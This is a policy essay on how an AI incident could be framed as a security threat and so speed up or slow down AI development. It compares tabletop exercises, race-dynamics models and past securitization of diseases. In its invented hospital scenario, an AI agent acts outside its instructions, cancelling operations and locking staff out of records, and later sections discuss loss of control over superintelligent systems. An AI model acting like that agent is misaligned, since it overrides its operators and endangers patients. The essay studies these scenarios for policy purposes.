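Governments may also respond to an incident with the kind of risk-based governance that Corry describes in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, using ordinary legislation to require tests, backups and accident reports. This usually slows companies only modestly, since they have to spend time on compliance but can continue their research.

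A threat described in strong language can still lead to ordinary policy. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) warns of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over autonomous systems, but it proposes a legally mandated scheme for handling incidents involving deployed systems, which a legislature could enact in the normal way. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* describes the same pattern in climate politics, where speakers often use the language of apocalypse but exceptional measures rarely follow. Governments instead adopt piecemeal technical solutions of the kind associated with risk management.

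A securitizing move may also fail. Development then continues at its old pace, unless the incident itself has frightened off customers or investors.

### An invented incident: nine days without hospital systems

In this invented incident, an American company sells hospitals in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The hospitals use it to schedule staff and order supplies. One day the agent begins cancelling operations and locking employees out of patient records. Doctors go back to paper, and ambulances drive past hospitals that can't take patients. The disruption lasts nine days, and about 40 people die who would probably have lived otherwise. Investigators establish that the agent acted outside its instructions. They also find that someone in China contacted the agent shortly before the disruption,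 but they cannot tell whether the contact made any difference.

The president's national security adviser could treat that contact as the most important fact. In a closed briefing, she tells the president and the congressional intelligence committees that a hostile state has rehearsed an attack on American hospitals, and that the nation might not survive a full one. She asks for retaliation, tighter export controls on chips and emergency money for military AI. If her audience agrees, the incident speeds up American AI development, and the company whose agent failed might win a defence contract.

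At a summit, the president could widen the same accusation by telling allied leaders that humanity will not be safe if an authoritarian state controls the most powerful AI. He would ask them to pool their computing power, share classified research and exclude Chinese scientists. His audience would be the allied governments and the parliaments that must pay for the programme. Development would accelerate inside the alliance. But China's government would hardly accept a version of humanity's interests that required China to lose, so the president could not win worldwide agreement, even though he presents the threat as one to all humanity.

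The secretary of homeland security might think the Chinese contact is irrelevant. He argues that the agent needed no foreign help to shut the nation's hospitals and that any similar system could do worse. He asks the president and a few senior legislators for an emergency order that suspends the agent nationwide and places the model in government custody. They agree, and the company's engineers move to a secure site, where they keep improving the model so that the government can defend against others like it.

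Meanwhile, a group of prominent AI scientists and the German health minister could present the same malfunction as a danger to everyone. At the United Nations, they call for a halt to the training of more capable agents, with inspectors in large data centres. Many governments may applaud, but the most important audience is the countries where the leading developers work, above all the United States and China. Development slows everywhere if both accept, but a refusal by either gives the other a strong reason to refuse too.

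These speakers may all fail to persuade their audiences. Health committees in the four legislatures might decide that hospitals had bought a poorly tested product. They could hold hearings and require independent tests, failure reports and paper backups. The new rules might delay sales to hospitals by months without much affecting research. Or a senator might make a securitizing move by demanding emergency powers over every AI company to save the nation. The move would fail if colleagues replied that courts and insurers could deal with a software failure.

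The players in the RAND exercise were similarly unsure who was behind the attack, and Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The players thought these options were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. Only a few steps, such as isolating compromised data centres and protecting critical infrastructure, made sense whoever was to blame.

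The exercise has limits as evidence. By the published count, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and no player had to persuade a legislature or a frightened public. The organizers also told the players who was responsible. A real government might never know this for certain, or might find out only after sending ships towards Taiwan.

### What tilts the choice

Speakers compete on unequal terms. In the hospital case, the health minister knows most about the damage, but the national security adviser can see the president that afternoon and cite intelligence that nobody else in the room has read. Scientists have authority on the agent's behaviour and can warn the world about it, but they cannot issue an emergency order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a contest between scientists and traditional political actors over whose knowledge should count, and link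 it to the contest over whether humanity or the nation is the referent object.

Evidence is distributed just as unevenly. Smith and colleagues' players noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, and that the government would need information from the owners or operators of the affected networks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence in exercises where senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the officials had to rely on whatever its developer chose to tell them about the risks.

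In the hospital case, the developer holds the agent's records, which gives it considerable influence over how the incident is presented. It would have a commercial interest in stressing the Chinese contact, because an attack is less embarrassing than a defective product. Intelligence agencies hold the evidence about the contact and can decide how much to declassify. Both the developer and the agencies can support the framing of a rival as the threat without lying, by releasing evidence they hold.

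The government may have its own interest in how an incident is presented. In the European exercises, the state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Shamir and colleagues report that acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic damage of moving against a strategic asset. Blaming a foreign culprit would spare ministers that admission. The players also had no agreed threshold for a crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were facing one. Such a delay gives more influence to whoever first offers a confident explanation.

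A securitizing actor benefits from being able to name an enemy. *Emergency measures*, a comparison of terrorism and climate change as security issues, examines why leading participants in the "war on terror" treated the two in radically different ways. Only terrorism gave them people to pursue. The comparison suggests that framing a rival as the threat has an initial advantage, although terrorism and climate change differ in many other ways, including how quickly their effects appear.

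An AI agent that acts on its own may partly close this gap. Once Smith and colleagues' players knew that AI agents were behind the attack, they began to treat software as an opponent. They asked about the agents' motivations and psychology and looked for ways to counterattack, up to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

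Existing agencies and their powers also shape how an incident is presented. Guo and Zhang argue that the urge to treat AI as a security matter is global, but that each jurisdiction acts on it through the institutions it already has. European officials might therefore handle the hospital agent as a faulty product, while the American Commerce Department would use export controls. Legislative committees specialize too, and one set up to watch China will naturally ask what an AI incident means for competition with China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the Washington think tank held in July 2026 for members of two House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The members played the American government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played the Chinese government.

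The type of harm affects which tools seem relevant. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), reporting on a different scenario in the *Infinite Potential* series, describe proposals for a crisis involving an AI-generated virus, including better disease surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence work. Public health agencies would have an obvious claim to part of that response, but not to part of the response to an attack on a power grid.

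### Is unfamiliar AI easier to securitize?

The public's familiarity with a technology may matter too. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, distinguishes commercial systems for general use ("low-AGI") from state systems for defence and intelligence ("high-AGI"), and predicts that state systems will be easier to securitize. He draws on construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people think concretely about things close to them and abstractly about distant things. Researchers who work with a commercial model every day know its faults and limits, and can weigh an official warning against that experience. Very few people have used a rival's classified military AI, so a warning about it meets little resistance.

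If the prediction holds in the hospital case, the national security adviser will have the more persuasive framing. Nurses who have worked with the agent for a year may regard it as a useful product that broke, but they have no similar experience against which to check a claim about a secret Chinese programme. Their familiarity with the agent would then make them less likely to accept that AI is the threat, while largely not affecting whether they accept that a rival is.

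This is a prediction that Max does not test systematically. He gives illustrations, such as American controls on advanced chips, and asks other researchers to find out which attempts at securitization succeed and why. The prediction is also partly circular, because he defines high-AGI as "securitized, state-grade architectures", and systems that governments have already securitized will look easy to securitize. The two categories can also overlap, since the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 shared an underlying model.

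Climate change suggests that distance alone is not enough to produce exceptional measures. Many warnings about it concern remote and abstract dangers, yet they have seldom led to such measures. Familiarity could even increase fear, since people who depend on a hospital system know what its failure would mean. Secrecy may also explain much of the pattern without any appeal to psychology. Max himself notes that security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme, which leaves potential critics without the facts they need to object.

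It also matters who is familiar with the technology. Millions of people may use a product without having any say in what the government does about it, and the users of Fable 5 had no say in the export controls. A proper test of Max's idea would record how well the people who could approve a measure knew the technology before an incident, then compare the claims they accepted with those they rejected.

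## How security framing can give defence agencies control and speed up development

An AI accident can lead a government to develop AI faster. If officials accept that the accident is a matter of national security, defence and intelligence agencies will probably get more say over AI. Because the accident shows how powerful AI is, officials may see the technology as strategically valuable and conclude that their country needs a system able to do so much harm. Security agencies would then gain money, access to the technology and the authority to classify it. Outsiders would see less of the work, and rival states would respond by speeding up their own.

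### From an accident to an arms race

Accidents can show power, incompetence or both. The hospital agent imagined in the previous section shut down hospitals in four countries for nine days. A general might be impressed by its power, while a hospital manager would see software that couldn't follow instructions. The process starts only if the people who matter see the accident as the general does. Adam Thierer notes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that proposals to nationalize AI followed the launch of ChatGPT, and came back after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. This is some evidence of how people react to displays of power, but neither event was an accident, and an accident that mainly revealed poor workmanship might not have the same effect.

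Officials must also believe that their own side can use the power. The Pentagon already leans towards that belief. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote a memo calling for an "AI-first warfighting force". The games website Attack of the Fanboy quotes the memo in *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, its summary of a *Washington Post* report. But an accident could equally convince officials that nobody can direct such systems reliably. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute warn that AI's poor performance could cause strategic and operational mistakes and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. If they are right, an accident is a reason to keep AI out of the armed forces.

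Agencies then need legal authority, a budget and some cooperation from the companies. American agencies already had some of this before the summer of 2026, including the NSA's classified testing of AI models. Courts can still block the agencies, Congress can withhold money, and a company can refuse the agencies' terms, as Anthropic did. Government funding may matter less than it did in earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, or about $100 billion today. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, that is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a private data-centre programme. A government could therefore speed up AI without paying for most of it, for example by guaranteeing contracts or approving power plants quickly.

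Secrecy reduces the number of people who can check the work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect an AI race to encourage secrecy, which would weaken public debate about the risks. Legislators with security clearance could still ask questions, but only if the agencies told them enough to know what to ask. A state would struggle to hide a large project completely, since satellites can see data centres and analysts can track electricity use and chip purchases. But these signs reveal only that the project exists, so a rival could learn that the United States was racing without learning how carefully, and would probably assume the worst.

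Finally, the rival has to notice the change, take it seriously and be able to respond. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that China may feel compelled to race if American talk of a race takes hold. China could also try to steal American models or sabotage the project, or treat the accident as a warning and slow down.

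Telling a sequence of five uncertain steps as a story makes it seem more likely than it is. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen only about a third of the time. But development could speed up as soon as the agencies started spending, even if the work stayed fairly open and no rival responded.

### When would a state slow down?

A simple comparison shows why a frightened government might still race. Let *p* be the probability of a disastrous accident that the state could prevent by slowing down, and *D* the damage it would do. Let *q* be the probability that slowing down would let a rival get ahead when it otherwise would not, and *L* the loss that would follow. A state that cares only about these two dangers slows down if

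p × D > q × L

In the invented example below, *D* and *L* are in arbitrary units of harm.

| | p | D | p × D | q | L | q × L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 500 | 50 | Race |
| After the incident | 6% | 1,000 | 60 | 20% | 600 | 120 | Race |

After the incident, officials think a disastrous accident is three times as likely as they did before. But they have also seen how much an AI system can do, so they expect to lose more if a rival has a better one. They also suspect the rival would take advantage of a pause, so they double *q*. Officials are now much more afraid of AI, yet the margin in favour of racing has grown from 30 units to 60. With the other numbers fixed, they would slow down only if they put *p* above 12%.

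Nobody can measure these quantities, so the way people present an incident matters a great deal. A national security adviser who blames a foreign state raises the estimates of *q* and *L*, while scientists who blame the technology raise the estimates of *p* and *D*. If security agencies take over the investigation, they control much of the evidence for both sides of the comparison.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, even though doing so also puts everyone else at risk.

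### The two losses are connected

The table treats accidents and defeat as separate dangers. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who fears defeat as much as supporters of a race do should also be more afraid of an accident. Defeat would be disastrous only if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. A system that could overpower such a country could also overpower the state that built it if that state lost control, so a high *L* implies a high *D*.

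It also implies a higher *p*. A state could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved so rapidly that other states couldn't keep up, perhaps because AI systems had begun to do AI research. Engineers would then have little time to develop new ways of controlling the systems, and the old ways might stop working. If the officials in the example had raised *p* to 13% for this reason, they would have slowed down.

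The rival's response changes *q* as well. In the table, officials assume that racing eliminates the 20% chance of falling behind. If the rival speeds up in response and keeps a 12% chance of winning, racing lowers the chance of falling behind by only eight percentage points, which is worth 48 units. That is less than the 60 units the state would save by preventing accidents, so it should slow down.

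But a disaster in the rival's laboratory could destroy both countries, so if the state slows down alone, it might prevent only half of the accident risk. That would reduce its saving from 60 units to 30. Since 30 is less than 48, it should race after all. These corrections are all reasonable, but some favour racing and others favour slowing down. The choice depends largely on whether the state expects its rival to slow down too.

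*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of this shared danger. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. The result depends on how bad the states think a loss of control would be, how far ahead one of them is, how much the winner gains and how sure they are about what it takes to build superintelligence. When the states are almost level, fear of the other's advantage tends to push both into a race. If both fear catastrophe enough, they pause, though in some cases only if they trust each other. In between, a leader may pause while the state behind it races to catch up.

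Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls to argue that fear of losing control is growing, which makes a pause more likely. An AI incident would probably add to that fear. It might also convince governments that superintelligence is possible and that the winner of the race to build it would gain a great deal. In the model, both beliefs encourage racing. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, the model shows that self-interest does not always favour racing.

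### Aschenbrenner's government project

The best-known argument for a government-led programme came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who wrote in 2024 that the free world risked losing to China. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that private companies could not develop superintelligence safely because their security was too weak to stop foreign spies and competition gave them reasons to neglect safety. He expected the government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, according to a summary of the essays published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

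Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would wake up to AI as suddenly as it mobilized for the Second World War and Covid. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter, he wrote that the government would then be "at the helm" and that the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that, without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He expected progress in AI's abilities to trigger the mobilization, so his forecast does not depend on an accident, though an accident could make it happen sooner.

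Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead over China would give the United States time to spend on safety when it mattered most, so he did not present the project as a choice of speed over safety. He disliked state control in general, and the blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes him as saying that he "would almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry". But he trusted American checks and balances to hold, as they had for over 200 years.

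His case is strongest on theft, because a company that cannot protect its models cannot keep a lead, and few companies can protect themselves from a determined intelligence service. His case is weaker on what would happen to the lead. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would let the United States win without attacking first, and that Washington would then want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration. In the table's terms, a state would slow down near the finish only if *q* had become very small, and the intelligence agencies would judge whether it had.

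### Why such a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind a race to build superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited.

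The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how far the project had got, or believed that it could win the race itself. But if China did not understand, there would be no need to race against it. A project of this size would also be very hard to hide. And if China had a good chance of winning, the race would be too close for the United States to take extra time for safety. Better security also creates a dilemma, because China might keep up by stealing the research if security were weak, but might attack if security were too strong for it to do so.

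Even if an American project avoided war and kept control of its AI, the few people in charge of the system would have an enormous advantage over everyone else in the country, including Congress and the courts. Katzke and Futerman argue that a successful American project could also end the liberal democracy that supporters of a race want to protect from a Chinese victory, especially if the government had built the system quickly and in secret.

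They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how inspections that miss some violations could still help. The data centres that would reveal a secret project would also help inspectors check an agreement.

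This is a strong reply to someone who wants to race all the way to a decisive advantage, but it is weaker against a government with a smaller aim. After an accident, officials might only want better AI for cyber defence, more military contracts and a modest lead over China. They could pursue all of these without believing in superintelligence, and China would have less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage, and they doubt that arms control could work for AI in general because its civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. Their argument therefore does not rule out a good deal of acceleration.

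An accident could also destroy the trust that restraint depends on. If each government suspects the other of causing or exploiting it, both may race even though they would prefer not to.

### Safety language and military standards

The AI Now Institute draws on the history of nuclear engineering to argue that warnings of extinction help to weaken military safety standards. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project, later helped to invent modern risk analysis. He thought engineers should estimate how dangerous a technology was, and a democratic society should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks people already accept.

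No society has settled on such a limit for AI. AI Now argues that AI companies and safety organizations have used their own judgements instead, and have loosened the meanings of established engineering terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A defence ministry could buy a model that its maker had "red-teamed", or tested by simulating attacks, even though no one had shown that it met the standard for other military equipment.

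Rendall and colleagues quote a related warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. A 10% risk is a thousand times Starr's limit of one in ten thousand. The comparison is rough, because Starr's figure is each person's yearly chance of death and loss of control might not kill everyone, but it shows how much more risk officials could accept if they feared a rival.

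The history also suggests that a race need not lower standards, since Starr worked out his limits during the Cold War. Khlaaf and West are less convincing about motives. Many people who warn of extinction want AI development to slow down or stop, and some oppose military AI altogether. Their language can unintentionally help the armed forces. In the comparison above, a scientist who says that AI could overpower any army hopes to raise *D*, but a general may take this as a reason to raise *L*.

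### The case for security control

Security agencies could also slow AI development. Fewer researchers would have clearance, and those with clearance could not freely discuss results with colleagues elsewhere and might have to use computers with no internet connection. Katzke and Futerman expect such conditions to discourage talented people from joining. They consider this a disadvantage of racing, but anyone who thinks AI is developing too fast could consider it a benefit.

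Defence agencies are also better than most companies at keeping secrets from foreign governments. If a rival can copy the most capable model, a pause at home mostly gives the rival time to catch up. Restricted access would also keep such a model away from criminals. Secrecy is never perfect, and Soviet spies obtained important information from the Manhattan Project. But even a delay of a year or two lowers the immediate danger of falling behind.

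A single controller could also enforce a pause. Competing companies each have reason to fear that the others will continue, but the head of one national project could order everyone to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the American government takes direct control of AGI development. It first recommends continuously assessing how difficult it is to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, a problem known as alignment. If alignment proved too difficult, the assessment would give the controller a reason to stop, which a company under commercial pressure might ignore.

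This is a good argument against competition between American companies, but a national project would still compete with China. Its director would face the same choice between *p* × *D* and *q* × *L*, and would probably work for an organization whose main duty was to prevent defeat. Fewer outside scientists could see the evidence for a pause or argue for one. Security control therefore seems more likely to prevent theft and misuse than to slow development, unless the government reaches an understanding with its rivals or political leaders decide that accidents are the greater danger.

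### Ownership, direction and influence

A government can gain control of AI through ownership, direction or influence. Ownership means holding shares in a company or taking it over entirely. Direction means giving a private company legally binding orders, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. Influence means relying on persuasion, contracts or the fear of what the government might do next. Defence agencies can get much of what they want through direction or influence, although people who argue about nationalization often mean ownership.

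In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies, and news organizations reported early talks between Trump administration officials and AI companies about government stakes or profit-sharing. Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" versions, in which it takes shares or a portion of the profits. He argues that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that competition and innovation would suffer. If he is right, a government that nationalized AI to beat China might slow its own progress.

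Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also opposed government ownership of AI companies. Asked on September 16 whether the government should take stakes in them, he replied "I hope not", BOL News reports. The administration had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a special "golden share" in U.S. Steel. Michael also opposed stronger regulation before products reach the market. His position broadly fits the rest of Pentagon policy, since the armed forces can buy the latest models, set conditions for their use and encourage faster development while private investors carry the financial risk.

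In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the left-wing journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize the AI companies without paying their owners. He describes their technology as a weapon of mass destruction and its control as a question of sovereignty. He objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, yet he would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to prioritize national security needs. Seizing the companies under this law could easily strengthen the agencies he distrusts, since they would have a strong claim to run companies seized in the name of defence.

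The same law came up in a dispute over the leadership of Nvidia, which makes the most widely used AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026 over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and the board reinstated him on November 23. The *Washington Post* then reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had considered using the law to pressure the board. A Pentagon official said the discussions "never happened", according to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026).

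The act does not explicitly allow the government to choose a company's chief executive. According to the *Post*'s sources, officials discussed using it indirectly, by making Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would reduce its profits. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* says the idea was put to Trump, but The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* says it was unclear whether it ever reached him. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not see the talks as a threat. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the *Post* that export controls would have been more effective.

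Nobody disputes that the administration intervened. Trump said he had spoken to the board and convinced it to bring Huang back, and Nvidia acknowledged receiving input from senior levels of the government. If the disputed report is accurate, officials also considered using their power to issue orders as a means of influence, which might have worked without their issuing one.

The officials in the *Post*'s account argued that national security required Huang's return, because the country depended on Nvidia and Nvidia depended on him. An alleged foreign spy's relationship with the head of a strategically important company is also an obvious security reason to keep him out of the job, and Nvidia was still investigating a foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang. The officials gave more weight to the danger of falling behind than to the danger inside the company, as the state in the table does.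 They made this argument although no AI accident had occurred, so tighter government control after a future accident would not by itself prove that the accident was the cause.

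## How disease outbreaks became security threats

After an AI incident, officials might decide that the danger is the technology itself, with no enemy state behind it. Governments' experience with that kind of threat comes mostly from infectious disease. Since 2000, the UN Security Council has adopted resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola, and national governments have used security language or emergency powers in response to bird flu and COVID-19. Calling a disease a security threat often brought money and attention, but it also gave soldiers a larger role in the response and did not stop states from suspecting one another.

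### HIV/AIDS in the Security Council

On July 17, 2000, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1308, its first on a health issue. The United States sponsored it, and 17 countries spoke in the debate (United Nations, 2000). The Council stated cautiously that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security" (UN Security Council, 2000).

The measures were mild too. The Council asked governments to consider voluntary HIV testing and counselling for the troops they sent on peacekeeping missions, and asked the Secretary-General to improve those troops' training in prevention. Neither request suspended a normal rule, so the resolution does not meet the definition of securitization used here.

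The delegates accepted the security argument only in part. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, called AIDS a global crisis that could contribute to armed conflict, but said the Council was not mainly responsible for tackling it. Ukraine's delegate spoke of a global emergency and wanted the General Assembly to lead. Namibia's delegate, Martin Andjaba, acknowledged that the issue did not fall directly under the Council's authority, and asked for affordable AIDS drugs.

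McInnes and Rushton (2013), in *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory*, argue that securitization is a matter of degree and can involve different actors and audiences at different levels. Their account fits this debate better than a yes-or-no verdict. They also found that speakers relied on factual claims about the disease, and that the security case weakened when people later doubted the evidence. Official language still grew stronger. A UN press release on the Security Council's second HIV resolution, *Unanimously Adopting 1983 (2011), Security Council Encourages Inclusion of HIV Prevention, Treatment* (2011), describes an existing commitment to address the pandemic as "a threat to international peace and security", which goes further than the Council did in 2000.

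Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, saw a dilemma in describing the disease as a security threat. Doing so could raise awareness and money, but it could also move the response from civil society to military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Donors might help only where their national interest was at stake, and governments could justify treating soldiers and elites first because these groups keep the state secure. Describing HIV as an overwhelming threat also makes it harder for campaigners to get people to see it as a normal illness. Elbe did not think securitization theory could resolve the dilemma, but he hoped that people who knew the dangers could reduce them.

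The Council's debate supports some of these worries. The resolution gave priority to soldiers, although they were a small part of the epidemic. Malaysia's delegate wanted mandatory training and strict medical checks for peacekeepers. Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, insisted on confidential test results and informed consent for every test. The Council kept testing voluntary, so the security argument did not override civil liberties in this case.

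It is harder to tell how much money the argument raised. Piot estimated that beating back the epidemic in Africa would cost $3 billion. Canada told the Council that it would spend $120 million over three years, compared with $22 million in 1999, but it had launched its plan the month before the vote. When President George W. Bush asked Congress in 2003 for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS abroad, he called the programme a work of mercy. But Feldbaume (2009) argues in *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus*, a history based partly on 27 interviews, that the links between the disease and national security had a major and under-recognized effect on efforts to fight the pandemic.

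### Bird flu and the dispute over virus samples

In 2005 and 2006 many governments feared that H5N1, a strain of bird flu that sometimes infects people, was about to cause a human pandemic. Elbe (2010), in *Haggling over viruses*, treats their response as a classic case of securitization. Barack Obama, then a new senator, warned with a colleague in the *New York Times* that a pandemic could kill millions and threaten the security of governments around the world. British emergency planners compared the danger to terrorism. The main audience was other governments, and more than 140 countries drew up pandemic plans, though many never tested them. By 2008 donors had pledged $2.7 billion and paid out $1.5 billion.

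Many governments also began to stockpile antiviral drugs and look for vaccines. Buying medicine in advance breaks no rule, so this is a weaker example of an exceptional measure than Elbe suggests. But it seriously affected other countries, because manufacturers could not meet the sudden demand. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, said that in 2005 she could not buy the drug Tamiflu for Indonesian patients because Western countries with no human cases had taken the stock. Australia and Thailand shared some of theirs. According to a later estimate, factories could make 2.5 billion doses of vaccine in the first year of an H5N1 pandemic and would need four years to supply the world.

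For about 50 years, countries had sent flu samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), whose laboratories used them to track the virus and prepare vaccines. In 2006 a journalist told Supari that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. WHO guidelines required the supplying country's consent before anyone passed a sample outside the network. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* reports that the WHO also acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without such consent. Indonesia stopped sharing samples in December 2006. By mid-February 2007 it had 81 human cases and 63 deaths, more deaths than any other country, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

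The fear of a pandemic made the samples valuable. Western governments needed them to protect their populations, and the Indonesian strain was more virulent than others, so a vaccine based on it would be especially useful. Supari later wrote that she was happy to learn this because it gave her country bargaining power. In February 2007 she turned down the WHO's offer of a better laboratory and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She wanted other countries to recognize Indonesia's right to the viruses found on its territory and to a share of anything made from them. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism*, an account of Indonesia's position, reports that most developing countries supported it. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* described the underlying dispute as unresolved.

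Each side came to suspect the other's motives. Supari accused the United States of using virus samples to develop biological weapons, a charge Elbe calls outlandish. She also wanted to expel an American naval laboratory that she suspected of sending viruses abroad, and the laboratory later closed. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* describes Western reluctance to give in to "viral blackmail". *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health*, an opinion piece in Project Syndicate, called Supari's idea of viral sovereignty dangerous and urged political leaders to take very strong action. *Viral sovereignty* reports that many people in global health began to doubt Indonesia's sincerity and competence when it refused to adopt the security approach to flu.

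Elbe attributes the dispute only partly to securitization. Some Indonesian officials thought Supari was using it to distract from political failures, and poor countries had complained about access to medicines long before bird flu. The commercial use of the samples would probably have caused a dispute anyway. Treating bird flu as a security threat made the dispute more urgent for Western governments and gave Indonesia more leverage.

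Elbe was also writing before the two sides reached a settlement in April 2011. The framework they agreed on, examined in *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, gives the sharing of benefits the same standing as the sharing of viruses. Indonesia's refusal had damaged cooperation for more than four years, but it also led to somewhat fairer rules. The question of what countries should receive for their samples came up again in negotiations over a pandemic treaty. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* counts the 2011 framework as a precedent.

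### Ebola and the use of soldiers

The Ebola outbreak in West Africa led to a much clearer securitizing move. In August 2014 Liberia's president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, declared a 90-day state of emergency and said that the survival of the state required extraordinary measures. Soldiers and police sealed off West Point, a crowded district of the capital, and fired on people who tried to get out. A teenage boy died, and the government lifted the quarantine after ten days. Legislators had gone along with the emergency, but in October the House of Representatives rejected Sirleaf's request for further powers to restrict movement and take property.

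On September 18, 2014, the Security Council determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. According to The Global Observatory, the Council had never before described a health issue that way, and the resolution had a record 134 co-sponsors. In the full text, published in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), the Council encouraged, urged and called on governments to act, but formally decided only to keep the matter on its agenda.

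The Council also asked states to lift general travel and border restrictions on the affected countries, and asked airlines and shipping companies to keep serving them. Isolation was making it harder to bring in help. Here, the Council used a claim about security to argue against one of the most common emergency measures.

UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the meeting that cases were doubling every three weeks. The response had to grow about twentyfold, by one estimate. He set up an emergency health mission, which closed at the end of July 2015 after about ten months.

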